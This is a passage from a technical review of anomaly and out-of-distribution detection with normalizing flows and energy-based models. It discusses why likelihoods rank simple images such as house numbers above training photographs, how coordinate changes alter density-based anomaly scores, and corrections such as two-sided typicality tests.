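Nalisnick and colleagues mainly studied Glow, a type of model known as a normalizing flow. A flow converts an image x into a vector z of the same size through reversible steps, and its density has an exact formula:

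log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The last part, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches the space around x. Training a flow doesn't require a partition function or sampling chains, so poor sampling can't explain the flow's mistakes.

The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower score means the image is more normal under the model. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so one bit per dimension is about 2,129 nats of negative log-likelihood, the scale on which free energy is measured.

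| Images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Test images from the training source | 3.46 | 2.96 |
| SVHN house numbers or MNIST digits | 2.39 | 1.83 |
| Constant image (mid-grey or black) | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Random pixels | 15.77 | 8.69 |

The average house-number image has a free energy about 2,290 nats lower than the average CIFAR-10 test image, and the grey image's is about 6,120 nats lower. A detector that flags images with free energy above a threshold would catch the random pixels but accept the grey image.

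PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the same reversal, as did Glow models trained on faces or ImageNet and tested on house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped either.

The reversal occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on photographs of house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density. A researcher who trains on simple images and tests on complex ones could therefore miss the problem.

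### The variance argument

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term caused the higher likelihood of house-number images, because that term was higher for them while log p(z) was slightly lower. They then trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and it still assigned house-number images a higher likelihood.

Their explanation starts by approximating log p near a point x₀ with a quadratic function. If the training data and the OOD data both have mean x₀, the linear terms cancel:

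mean log p(OOD) − mean log p(training) ≈ ½ tr[H(Σ_OOD − Σ_training)]

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, each Σ is a covariance matrix, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Near a peak of the density, log p curves downwards in every direction, so data with less variance have a higher average log-density.

For the constant-volume Glow, this formula reduces to a weighted sum of the variance differences in the three colour channels, with non-negative weights. The variances below are sums over all pixel positions, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

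| Colour channel | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

SVHN's images of house numbers vary less than CIFAR-10's images in every colour channel, so the formula predicts a higher density for them whatever the weights are. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They tested this further by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both kinds of image.

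The argument uses a quadratic approximation that Nalisnick and colleagues call crude. It treats the two means as equal, but they are only roughly so, with differences of up to 38 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. It also ignores correlations between pixels and sets the flow's second derivatives to zero, which makes the flow a linear map and its density a single Gaussian. The real flow computes its shifts with neural networks and isn't linear, so the derivation doesn't support Nalisnick and colleagues' claim that the reversal would occur for any parameter values.

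For one Gaussian component, however, the argument is exact. The energy is |v − μ|² / (2σ²), so the average energy of any data with mean μ is their total variance divided by 2σ². If two datasets both have mean μ, the one with the smaller total variance therefore always gets lower average energy.

The same formula shows that pixel variance can explain only part of the reversal. Under a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 with equal variance in every direction, the average energy is 1,536 nats for CIFAR-10 and about 1,266 for SVHN, assuming the two datasets have the same mean. This difference of 270 nats has the same sign as Glow's gap but is only about an eighth as large.

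Correlations between neighbouring pixels could explain much of the rest. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.95, as with the two thermometers earlier. The table gives average energies under a Gaussian with the correct covariance.

| Data | Variance of each pixel | Correlation | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
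| Less contrast | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Smoother | 1 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Smoother, with more contrast | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The images in the last row vary more at each pixel than the training data but still have lower energy. Neighbouring pixels rarely differ much in the training data, so large differences between them raise the energy sharply. Smooth images have few such differences, so their energy is low.

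A mixture of several components can behave differently. In the earlier example of normal readings clustered around −3 and 3, a set of readings stuck at 0 has the same mean as the data and no variance, but its energy is 3.8 nats above that of the cluster centres and well above the average for normal readings.

### High density in many dimensions

A blank input can have the lowest possible energy even under a perfect model. If inputs have 1,000 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, their energy is half the squared norm, apart from a constant. This averages 500, with a standard deviation of 22. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector's threshold is about 553, so it misses an all-zero input, whose energy is 0.

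| Input | Energy | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 500 ± 22 | 1% |
| All zeros | 0 | 0% |
| Normal input with every value halved | 125 ± 6 | practically 0% |
| Normal input with one coordinate set to 6 | 517.5 ± 22 | about 6% |

The all-zero input, at the centre, has the highest density, but the distance of normal inputs from it is nearly always close to 31.6, the square root of 1,000. Fewer than one in 10^20 lies within a distance of 25. The region around the centre has so little volume that it holds almost no probability, despite its high density. Nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell called the typical set.

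The coordinate at 6 standard deviations shows a different weakness. A value this extreme would occur in about one of 500,000 normal inputs, but it adds only 18 nats to the total energy, less than the total's normal spread. Separately flagging any input whose largest coordinate exceeds 4.4 standard deviations would also give about 1% false alarms, and would catch this input every time. A single coordinate must reach about 10 standard deviations before the energy score catches it half the time.

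### An early energy model on CIFAR-10

Deep energy networks do not need a flow's reversible steps or volume term, so they might have avoided the problem. Du and Mordatch (2019) tested this in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using short Langevin chains and compared its AUROC with those of Glow and PixelCNN++, which predicts pixels one at a time.

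| OOD images | Energy model | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant images | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Textures | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| SVHN | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Interpolations between CIFAR-10 images | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Uniform noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The energy model did better than the others on SVHN, textures and constant images, but it still rated constant images as more normal than real photographs 70% of the time. Uniform noise, which every model detected perfectly, raises all three models' averages. Without it, the energy model averages 0.53, barely better than guessing.

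Du and Mordatch give two likely reasons for the improvement. Training raises the energy of the model's own samples, which should remove spurious low-energy regions, and the network can use the whole image at once. The comparison doesn't separate the two.

The interpolations test the variance argument. If they are weighted averages of two photographs, they have less contrast than the originals. An equal blend of two unrelated photographs has half the variance, so a single Gaussian would give it much lower energy. But all three models scored the interpolations as more unusual on average. A blend contains edges from both photographs and is smooth only where both are smooth, so this result suggests that detail affects these scores more than contrast does.

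### Three training methods compared

Comparing training methods helps show whether a result comes from the energy-based approach or from one way of training it. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) tested three. The first was persistent contrastive divergence, with 100 Langevin steps because training with 20 consistently diverged. The second was sliced score matching, which estimates the score matching loss along random directions. The third was VERA, which trains a second network to supply samples. The baselines were a normalizing flow and the logit energy of a classifier.

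The models were trained on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and two tabular datasets. For the tabular tests, one or two classes were left out of the training data, and their records served as out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. For the image tests, the OOD inputs were images from other collections, noise, constant images and images with unscaled pixel values.

The results are AUC-PR scores with normal inputs as the positive class. With equal numbers of normal and OOD inputs, guessing gives 50% and a completely reversed ranking gives 1 − log 2, or 30.7%, which recurs in the results. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the table shows the mean and standard deviation across runs, except for the flow, which has a single value.

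| OOD images | Flow | Contrastive divergence | Score matching | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 31.6 | 60.7 ± 24.6 | 45.8 ± 7.2 | 37.3 ± 4.7 |
| Textures | 50.2 | 76.2 ± 17.4 | 48.8 ± 4.3 | 46.3 ± 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.3 | 50.5 ± 2.1 | 53.8 ± 3.1 | 56.0 ± 2.7 |
| Constant images | 30.9 | 58.8 ± 28.2 | 47.2 ± 15.6 | 31.5 ± 0.7 |
| Noise | 83.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 70.3 ± 31.4 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

The flow and VERA almost always ranked constant images as less unusual than normal images. Contrastive divergence did better on average, but its standard deviation was 28 points, so some runs must have detected constant images well while others failed badly. An engineer who trained only one model could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the method.

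The CIFAR-100 results are somewhat optimistic, and the other rows are fairer tests, because the researchers selected their models using validation images from CIFAR-100 and from CelebA, a collection of face images.

The flow did better than all three energy models on both tabular datasets. On the harder one, sensor readings from electric motors, it reached 94.4%, compared with 72.8% for contrastive divergence, 67.1% for score matching and 45.7% for VERA. Elflein and colleagues conclude that energy-based models have no consistent advantage over flows.

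### Labels, embeddings and bottlenecks

Elflein and colleagues suspected that their models were learning local pixel patterns, which many kinds of image share, rather than the images' content. They tried three ways to change this.

They first added a classification loss, as in a joint energy model. This helped the models trained on clothing detect digits. AUC-PR on MNIST rose from 31.7% to 83.5% with contrastive divergence and from about 68% to over 99% with the other two methods. But labels often failed to help the models trained on CIFAR-10. With contrastive divergence, AUC-PR fell from 60.7% to 45.1% on SVHN. It fell from 58.8% to 31.3% on constant images, which means the model ranked normal and unusual images in almost completely the wrong order.

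Giving more weight to the classification loss also made the density grow exponentially in regions far from the training data. This resembles the behaviour of ReLU classifiers described earlier, and it makes extreme inputs harder to detect.

The researchers then trained energy models on the internal features of a classifier instead of on pixels. With contrastive divergence, AUC-PR rose to 97.4% on SVHN house numbers and 99.9% on constant images. The other two methods also improved on both. But when the house numbers had pixel values from 0 to 255, instead of the scaled values used in training, contrastive divergence and VERA gave every one of them lower energy than any normal image, in every run. Checking the pixel range would have caught all of these images.

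Finally, they inserted bottlenecks, layers that compress the features to a fifth of their original size, after each block of the network. For contrastive divergence on CIFAR-10, their summary lists an average improvement of 20% on other image collections, but the detailed results don't match this figure. AUC-PR rose from 60.7% to 78.0% on SVHN but fell on textures, faces and LSUN scenes, and the average over the five collections fell from 57.1% to 55.9%. On constant images, AUC-PR rose from 58.8% to 79.7%.

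### Energy models for images in 2026

Newer energy-based models generate much better images. Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, trained a 609-million-parameter transformer on ImageNet. A pretrained autoencoder compresses each image into a code, and the transformer computes the energy of that code, so its score describes the density of codes, not pixels.

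The normal inputs were 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and the unusual inputs came from four out-of-distribution (OOD) collections. The comparison models are the diffusion model DiT and SiT-REPA, a related model trained to align its features with those of the pretrained vision network DINOv2. The table gives the AUROCs.

| OOD images | Energy model | DiT | SiT-REPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.904 | 0.777 | 0.780 |
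| Textures | 0.687 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.640 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.636 | 0.669 | 0.481 |
| Average | 0.717 | 0.598 | 0.549 |

The energy model did well on iNaturalist but poorly on the two scene collections, and DiT outperformed it on Places365. The diffusion models are weak baselines here because their scores are denoising errors at a single noise level rather than density estimates. The logit energy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier reached 0.90 on far-OOD images in the benchmark described earlier, although the two tests may not have used the same collections.

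The energy model's training also aligned its features with DINOv2. Lee and colleagues argue that alignment alone can't explain its advantage, since SiT-REPA, which is also aligned, scored close to its unaligned counterpart, SiT (average 0.573). But SiT-REPA's score is its denoising error, which may benefit less from better features. Comparing the energy model with and without alignment would be more informative. Lee and colleagues did this with a smaller model, but measured only image quality.

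The total energy is the sum of three outputs from different depths of the network, so testing each output separately could show directly what the energy responds to. Images generated with the first output alone had realistic local texture but no overall structure, while the last output captured only coarse content. If shared local patterns cause the poor results on scenes, the last output should detect scenes better than the first. The study doesn't report separate detection results for the three outputs.

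Chand and Jacob (2026), in *Annealed Langevin Posterior Sampling (ALPS)*, derived an energy model from a diffusion model trained on photographs of faces. They compared the energies of 1,000 images each from the training source, CelebA (also faces) and a collection of animal images. The animal images had higher energies than the training source, but the energies of the CelebA faces largely overlapped with it. Chand and Jacob treat this overlap as evidence that the model has learned what faces look like, but it also means the score can't reliably separate the two sources of faces. They show only histograms and don't report an AUROC.

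Their results on medical images are a clearer reason for caution about low energy. They reconstructed brain scans from incomplete measurements and recorded the average energy of the reconstructions. They measured accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better.

| Reduction in measurements | Average energy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 109,000 | 40.9 dB |
| 6-fold | 86,000 | 39.5 dB |
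| 8-fold | 52,000 | 32.1 dB |

In the scan results, the least accurate reconstructions have the lowest energy. Chand and Jacob explain that with fewer measurements, the algorithm relies more on the energy model and so produces images with lower energy. In a separate test, they filled in missing pixels in 100 different ways under the same conditions, and lower energy went with higher accuracy. They suggest using energy to judge quality when no reference image is available, but the scan results show that this can fail when the amount of measured data varies.

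Using the digit model described earlier, Zemouri found that the checkpoints best at detecting OOD images were not always the best at generating images. Good samples are therefore weak evidence that a model will detect OOD images well.

None of these three studies reports a result for constant images or other deliberately simple inputs, so they don't show whether recent energy models have overcome the weakness that Du and Mordatch measured in 2019. The omission matters most for Chand and Jacob's model, whose energy is half the squared difference between an image and a denoised version of it. A denoiser may leave a plain grey image almost unchanged, which would give the image an energy close to zero.

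### Shared local patterns and image complexity

*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) reviews work that attributes the reversal to image backgrounds, the complexity of the input, low-level features that most images share, and the difference between high density and typicality. These explanations overlap, and different ones seem to matter for blank images and for house numbers.

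A rough count of bits shows why local patterns can dominate the score. Glow uses 3.46 bits per dimension, or about 10,600 bits in total, to describe a CIFAR-10 test image. Knowing which of the ten classes the image belongs to could reduce that total by at most 3.3 bits on average. Maximum likelihood training therefore rewards a model far more for predicting each pixel from its neighbours than for recognising the object in the image. Images of house numbers take about 3,300 fewer bits than CIFAR-10 images, and a difference that large must come mostly from pixel detail.

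The improvement from classifier features supports this explanation, because those features discard much of the pixel detail. In another test, Elflein and colleagues adjusted Fashion-MNIST images to maximize their likelihood under each model. The images became hard to tell apart under the model trained without labels, but largely kept their type of clothing under a model trained with labels.

Elflein and colleagues also tested smoothness directly by replacing blocks of random pixels with their averages. Models trained without labels gave higher likelihood to images with larger blocks. They chose averaging because it keeps the mean brightness the same, but averaging a block of k × k independent pixels also divides their variance by k². Unless they restored the contrast afterwards, the test can't separate the effect of smoothness from that of lower variance.

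Complexity explains the blank images particularly well. Suppose a model divides each photograph into 64 patches and treats them as independent. Each patch is blank with probability 0.1, and otherwise shows one of a million equally likely patterns. An entirely blank image then has a probability of 10^−64, while a particular photograph with 6 blank patches and 58 detailed ones has a probability of about 10^−357. The model would almost never generate the blank image, but that image is still about 10^293 times as probable under the model as the photograph.

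Whether the blank image's low energy is an error depends on the data. If patches were independent, the blank image would in fact be more probable than any particular photograph. If photographs contain blank patches of sky but are never entirely blank, the model has learned the patches correctly but not how they combine.

### Typical sets and intrinsic dimension

Under the typical set explanation, the model's density may be correct. Images of house numbers could have high density but occupy so little volume that the model would almost never generate one. The all-zero input in the Gaussian example goes undetected for the same reason.

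Typicality in this sense doesn't fully separate house numbers from normal photographs, because their scores overlap. If both sets of scores are Gaussian with equal spread, Glow's AUROC of 0.24 in Du and Mordatch's test corresponds to a shift of one standard deviation. A lower limit that rejected 5% of normal photographs would then catch only about 26% of house numbers, because the rest have energies in the normal range.

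Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which data can vary freely. A region where it is low can have a very high density but contain very little of the total probability. Suppose a model of 1,000-dimensional data assigns nearly all its probability to region A and a millionth to region B. Region A has a width of 1 in 500 directions and 0.01 in the other 500, while region B has a width of 1 in 400 directions and 0.01 in the other 600. Region B's volume is 10^200 times smaller, so its density is about 10^194 times higher.

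If simple images vary in fewer directions than complex ones, they could have very high density in the same way. This could be tested directly by estimating the intrinsic dimension around individual images and checking whether it is low for the images with reversed scores.

Elflein and colleagues expected energy-based models to detect unusual inputs better than flows because their networks can discard redundant directions, while a flow has to keep them all. The energy-based models had no consistent advantage, so the researchers concluded that this ability matters little. The result is weaker evidence about intrinsic dimension itself, because an energy-based model still defines its density over every pixel, whatever its network discards.

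### Estimation error

A model may also have learned the wrong density. Runs that use the same data and training method should agree if they all estimate the density accurately, but runs trained with contrastive divergence gave very different results from one another on SVHN and constant images. This is strong evidence that some energy models learned the wrong density. One likely cause is sampling that never reaches certain low-energy regions.

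Flows give exact likelihoods for the trained model, so any estimation error in them must take a different form. Averaging five models barely changed the result, so if estimation error is responsible, separate training runs must share it, for example because the network's design favours local patterns. Researchers can't measure this error directly because nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs.

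### Is the SVHN test itself flawed?

Xiao, Zenn and Bamler raised a different objection in 2023, reporting that the official training and test sets of SVHN, the house-number dataset, do not follow the same distribution. The mismatch has little effect on digit classifiers but can seriously distort likelihood comparisons for generative models.

The flaw matters most for models trained on SVHN, because the test images don't fairly represent the training images. It could also change the size of the gap in the CIFAR-10 experiment, since Nalisnick and colleagues used only the test set, but it can't by itself explain the reversal. A model trained on CIFAR-10 was trained on neither part of SVHN, so every house number is OOD for it. The same reversal also occurs between clothing and handwritten digits, and with constant images, none of which come from SVHN.

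## Why an exact density would not settle what is unusual

Even if training made the free energy equal the true negative log-likelihood up to a constant, a detector could still flag the wrong inputs, because an input's density depends on the scale chosen to record it.

### One event on several scales

A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so stretching part of a scale lowers the density there. If y = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates, then

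p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant of ∂f/∂x measures how much f stretches the space around x, so changing coordinates from x to f(x) adds log |det ∂f/∂x| to each input's negative log-density.

Suppose the gaps between requests to a server follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 second. The density at a gap of x seconds is exp(−x), so the negative log-density is x. An engineer could instead record the logarithm of the gap, the rate 1/x, or the fraction of all gaps that are shorter. Each version contains the same information. The table gives the negative log-density on each scale.

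| Gap in seconds | Gap, x | log x | Rate, 1/x | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.62 | 9.22 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.39 | 1.78 | 0 |

The gap of 0.01 is the most normal of the three when measured in seconds, but the most unusual once we take logarithms. Percentile ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every gap gets the same score on that scale.

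At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector that measures the gaps between requests in seconds flags gaps longer than 3.0 seconds. One that uses the logarithm of the gap flags gaps shorter than 0.042 seconds or longer than about 4.8 seconds. Both detectors have an exact density, but they agree on only about a sixth of their alarms. A rapid burst of requests would set off only the second detector.

### The invariance principle

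Le Lan and Dinh argue that this should not happen. They start from classification, where a perfect classifier should give a photograph the same label whether it receives the pixels or an encrypted copy. The format may affect what a classifier learns from limited data, but this effect should disappear with unlimited data and model capacity. They propose that, in the same ideal setting, a continuous, invertible change of representation should never change which events count as anomalies.

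Density thresholds break this principle, as the percentile ranks above show. In several dimensions, the same method replaces the first coordinate with its percentile rank, and each later coordinate with its percentile rank among inputs that share the same earlier coordinates. The data then fill a unit cube evenly, so every input has the same density and no density threshold can separate one input from another. A typicality test, which flags inputs whose log-density is far from the average, also fails because every input's log-density equals the average.

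A second construction gives each input any score s(x) that an adversary wants. It leaves every coordinate unchanged except the last, which becomes

z_D = ∫ p(x_1, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x_1, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt, from t = 0 to t = x_D

This stretches the space by p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. The proof assumes that p is positive throughout a convex region and that s is continuous and stays above some positive number. The logarithm in the server example works the same way, with p/s = 1/x and so s(x) = x exp(−x). There the integral has to start at 1 because the integral of 1/x from 0 is infinite.

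For example, suppose a region contains 5% of the data, all of it normal, and s is 0.1 inside the region and 1 outside. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would then flag exactly that region and miss every anomaly.

Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap a normal input with an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. They spread the data evenly over a cube, rotate a small region around the two points by half a turn, and then reverse the first step. Training a network to turn data into a standard Gaussian therefore does not determine which inputs end up in the tails.

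### What preprocessing decides

These constructions are deliberate, but ordinary preprocessing can also change the ranking a great deal. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated particle collisions by training one normalizing flow on the masses of the two main jets of particles in each collision and another on the logarithms of those masses. The 1% of collisions that each flow ranked as most anomalous overlapped by only about 20%. Fitting errors could explain some of the disagreement, and comparing two flows trained on the same scale would show how much.

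In *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) warn that outlier detection inherently misses any new signal that does not fall in a low-density region of the chosen representation.

Standardising each column of the data before training a Boltzmann machine multiplies every density by the same constant, so it does not change the ranking under an exact density. It can still change the ranking under a real model, such as a Gaussian RBM whose variance has a floor.

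A log transform changes the ranking because it subtracts log x from the negative log-density for each transformed column. Compared with a model of raw amounts, a model of log amounts raises the score of a $1 payment by 9.2 nats relative to a $10,000 payment, so small payments become easier to flag and large ones harder.

The rank transform that Lezmi and colleagues recommend for Gaussian RBMs can hide an anomaly. In the earlier example, normal readings cluster around −3 and 3, so a reading of 0 is rare. But 0 is also the median, so the transform moves it to the centre of a standard normal distribution, where the density is highest. The anomaly could then be detected only through its relationship to other columns.

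Binning replaces the density with the probability of each bin, so which values look unusual depends on where the bin edges are. With bins one second wide, the server gap of 0.01 falls in a bin that holds 63% of gaps, and the gap of 1 falls in one that holds 23%. If the edges are powers of ten, the shares are 9% and 37%, so the gap of 1 is now in the more probable bin. With Niimi's equally filled bins, no single numerical value could be much rarer than another, so the detector had to rely mainly on unusual combinations of values.

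### Defending a chosen scale

A supporter of density scores can reject the invariance principle by arguing that a representation defines which events are close together, as well as labelling them. For example, an engineer who measures a tank's temperature in degrees may believe that a one-degree difference matters equally at every temperature. Low density then means that few normal readings lie within a degree of the one being scored, which is a sensible definition of unusual. Stretching the scale would change which readings count as close, and therefore what "unusual" means.

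Le Lan and Dinh's own swapping result strengthens this reply. A change of coordinates can swap any two interior points without changing the distribution, so a detector that uses only the distribution of normal data and satisfies the principle must treat both points alike. It must therefore flag every interior point or none. Any useful detector needs information beyond the distribution, and a meaningful scale is one way to provide it. Le Lan and Dinh also conclude that anomaly detection needs explicit prior knowledge, so the remaining disagreement is about whether the default scale is good enough.

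The reply requires the user to explain why equal distances on the chosen scale are equally important for the task, preferably before seeing which inputs the detector flags. This is feasible for a temperature but much harder for an image. Most image files store brightness on a scale where light intensity is roughly the stored value raised to the power of 2.2. Two plain images of CIFAR-10 size might have stored values at a quarter and three-quarters of the maximum. Under an exact density, converting both to light intensity would raise the brighter image's free energy by about 4,050 nats relative to the darker one's. That exceeds the 2,290-nat gap between CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers under Glow. Neither scale is obviously the right one for finding strange images.

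Distance between pixel values can also disagree with what people notice. Le Lan and Dinh built an image in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube 10 units wide in colour space. About 0.1% are white and lie in a cube 1 unit wide. The black cube has 1,000 times the volume, so the two groups have the same density. The white pixels look like obvious outliers, but a density threshold treats them as being as normal as the black ones. It flags only a few dark grey pixels. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.)

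If several scales are equally defensible, the user can try more than one, as Kasieczka and colleagues advise. The user can also compare two densities in a likelihood ratio, where the stretching factor cancels.

### Inputs that normal data could never contain

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) raise a different objection in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. If an input is impossible under the normal distribution, its true density is zero in any coordinates, so changing coordinates cannot rank it above a normal input. They consider it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10's source would never produce a house number, even in an infinite sample. Under that assumption, an exact density would detect every house number, and the high densities that real models assign to them must be estimation errors.

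This conflicts with the typical set explanation of the image reversals. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that a detector check whether an input lies in the model's typical set. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) developed a related test and argued that the model isn't necessarily wrong when likelihood tests fail.

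Zhang and colleagues object that if house numbers can have high density under the true distribution, that distribution can also produce them, so no detector could separate the two sources perfectly. They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If 100 independent bits are each 1 with probability 75%, typical sequences contain about 75 ones. The all-ones sequence lies outside the typical set, yet it is about 8.5 × 10^11 times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-ones sequence would keep the set the same size and slightly raise its total probability.

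One persuasive argument is that a tiny estimation error could completely reverse the ranking of normal and impossible inputs. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal inputs and 10,000 impossible ones, and a model moves 1% of the probability from the normal inputs to the impossible ones, spread evenly. Each impossible input now has a probability of 1 in a million, while each normal input has slightly less, so the model ranks every impossible input as more normal than any normal one. Yet the average log-likelihood of normal data falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 impossible inputs, moving 0.01% of the probability would have the same effect and lower the average by only 0.0001 nats. Such a model would still generate excellent samples and score well on held-out data.

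Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ to give low density to chosen OOD images, and its likelihood on normal images stayed high. This suggests that the network can represent a density without the reversal, but that ordinary training doesn't produce one. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that many different density models can fit the same training data, and that a single trained model does not reflect this uncertainty.

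The case for estimation error is strong but incomplete, because nobody can test whether house numbers are impossible under CIFAR-10's source. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs makes every image possible. Nobody can settle the question from the data either, because if a group of strange images had a total probability of one in a million, a training set of 50,000 photographs would probably contain none of them, whether their individual densities were high or low.

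Good outlier detection does not show that a model's density is accurate. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, by Wang, Dai and colleagues, reports that some energy-based models correctly give outliers lower likelihoods even though the models' densities can be inaccurate away from the data.

### Density and the probability of being out-of-distribution

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors measure the wrong thing. Most of their paper concerns classifiers. A network trained to distinguish cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck, because it never needed to learn to tell dogs from vehicles. In their tests of 14 ImageNet models on three OOD collections, the logit energy accepted over 60% of OOD images on average at the usual threshold. This part of their argument does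 not apply to a Boltzmann machine trained without labels.

Their objection to density does apply. The probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of normal data provides only the denominator. In their example, normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the model is a Gaussian with mean μ, the best fit is μ = 0, but detection improves as μ moves away from the OOD data. The last column below adds a case they do not consider, where the OOD data have mean −2.

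| Model mean μ | Loss in average log-likelihood | AUROC, OOD mean 2 | AUROC, OOD mean −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| −1 | 0.5 nats | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 50 nats | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The wrong models do better only if the OOD data lie on the expected side. A user who doesn't know where anomalies will appear has good reason to prefer the exact density.

Li and colleagues found similar conflicts in real models. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix. Detection of unfamiliar classes steadily improved as the fit worsened. This shows that a higher likelihood does not guarantee better detection. It is weaker evidence about an exact density, since real features need not follow any of these mixtures.

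Another of their examples concerns the level of detail. Suppose the normal data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common and each breed equally common within its species. A model that learns the frequency of every breed will give each dog breed one hundredth the probability of each cat breed. These probabilities are correct but useless for finding animals that are neither dogs nor cats. The same can happen in a table of customers if one occupation has many subcategories and another has few.

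Typicality has the same weakness, because it depends on which property the user checks. In the earlier example with 1,000 Gaussian coordinates, the all-zero input is far too close to the centre to be typical, but the average of its coordinates is typical. An input of all ones lies at a typical distance from the centre, so it has a typical free energy, but its average is 31.6 standard deviations from 0.

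Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, even with a perfect model of normal data, every score computed from a single input fails against some alternative distribution. For example, a fault could make two independent Gaussian sensors always report the same value while keeping the usual distribution of distances from the centre. The free energies would have the same distribution as before, so the AUROC would be 0.5.

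A defender of density can answer Li and colleagues in two ways. If OOD inputs are impossible under the normal distribution, p(x) is zero for all of them and an exact density detects them perfectly. Or, if anomalies are spread evenly over the input space, p(x | OOD) is constant, and ranking by low density is the same as ranking by the ratio of the two densities. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop interpreted his 1994 method the second way. But whether anomalies are spread evenly depends on the scale, so the user still has to justify the representation.

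The objection is also weaker for anomalies than for OOD inputs, a distinction Li and colleagues draw themselves. Once the scale is fixed, a meteorologist looking for rare temperatures needs p(x) but not p(x | OOD).

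## Corrections and tests before relying on the score

Changing how a detector uses the free energy can sometimes stop it from accepting blank images or depending on an arbitrary scale. The changes below fix such failures, but each makes some other kind of input harder to detect.

### Flagging scores that are too low

Blank images and house numbers often have unusually low free energies, so a detector can flag scores on both sides of the normal range. The two-sided score is

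T(v) = |F(v) − F̄|

where F̄ is the average free energy of normal data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* defines the test with the negative log-likelihood and its average. Both contain log Z, which cancels, so an energy-based model can run the test without knowing Z.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez et al., 2019) applied this score to single images, using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.845 on SVHN house numbers but fell from 0.621 to 0.458 on CelebA faces.

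A short formula explains most of this. Suppose normal and OOD scores are both Gaussian with the same spread, and the ordinary one-sided score has an AUROC of A. The two-sided score then has an AUROC of

A² + (1 − A)²

For house numbers the formula gives 0.848, almost exactly the measured value. But if A is between 0.5 and 1, the result is always lower than A, so the two-sided test does worse wherever the ordinary score already worked. For example, an AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.82. For faces the formula gives 0.53 and the measured value is lower, which would happen if the faces' scores were less spread out than those of the CIFAR-10 images.

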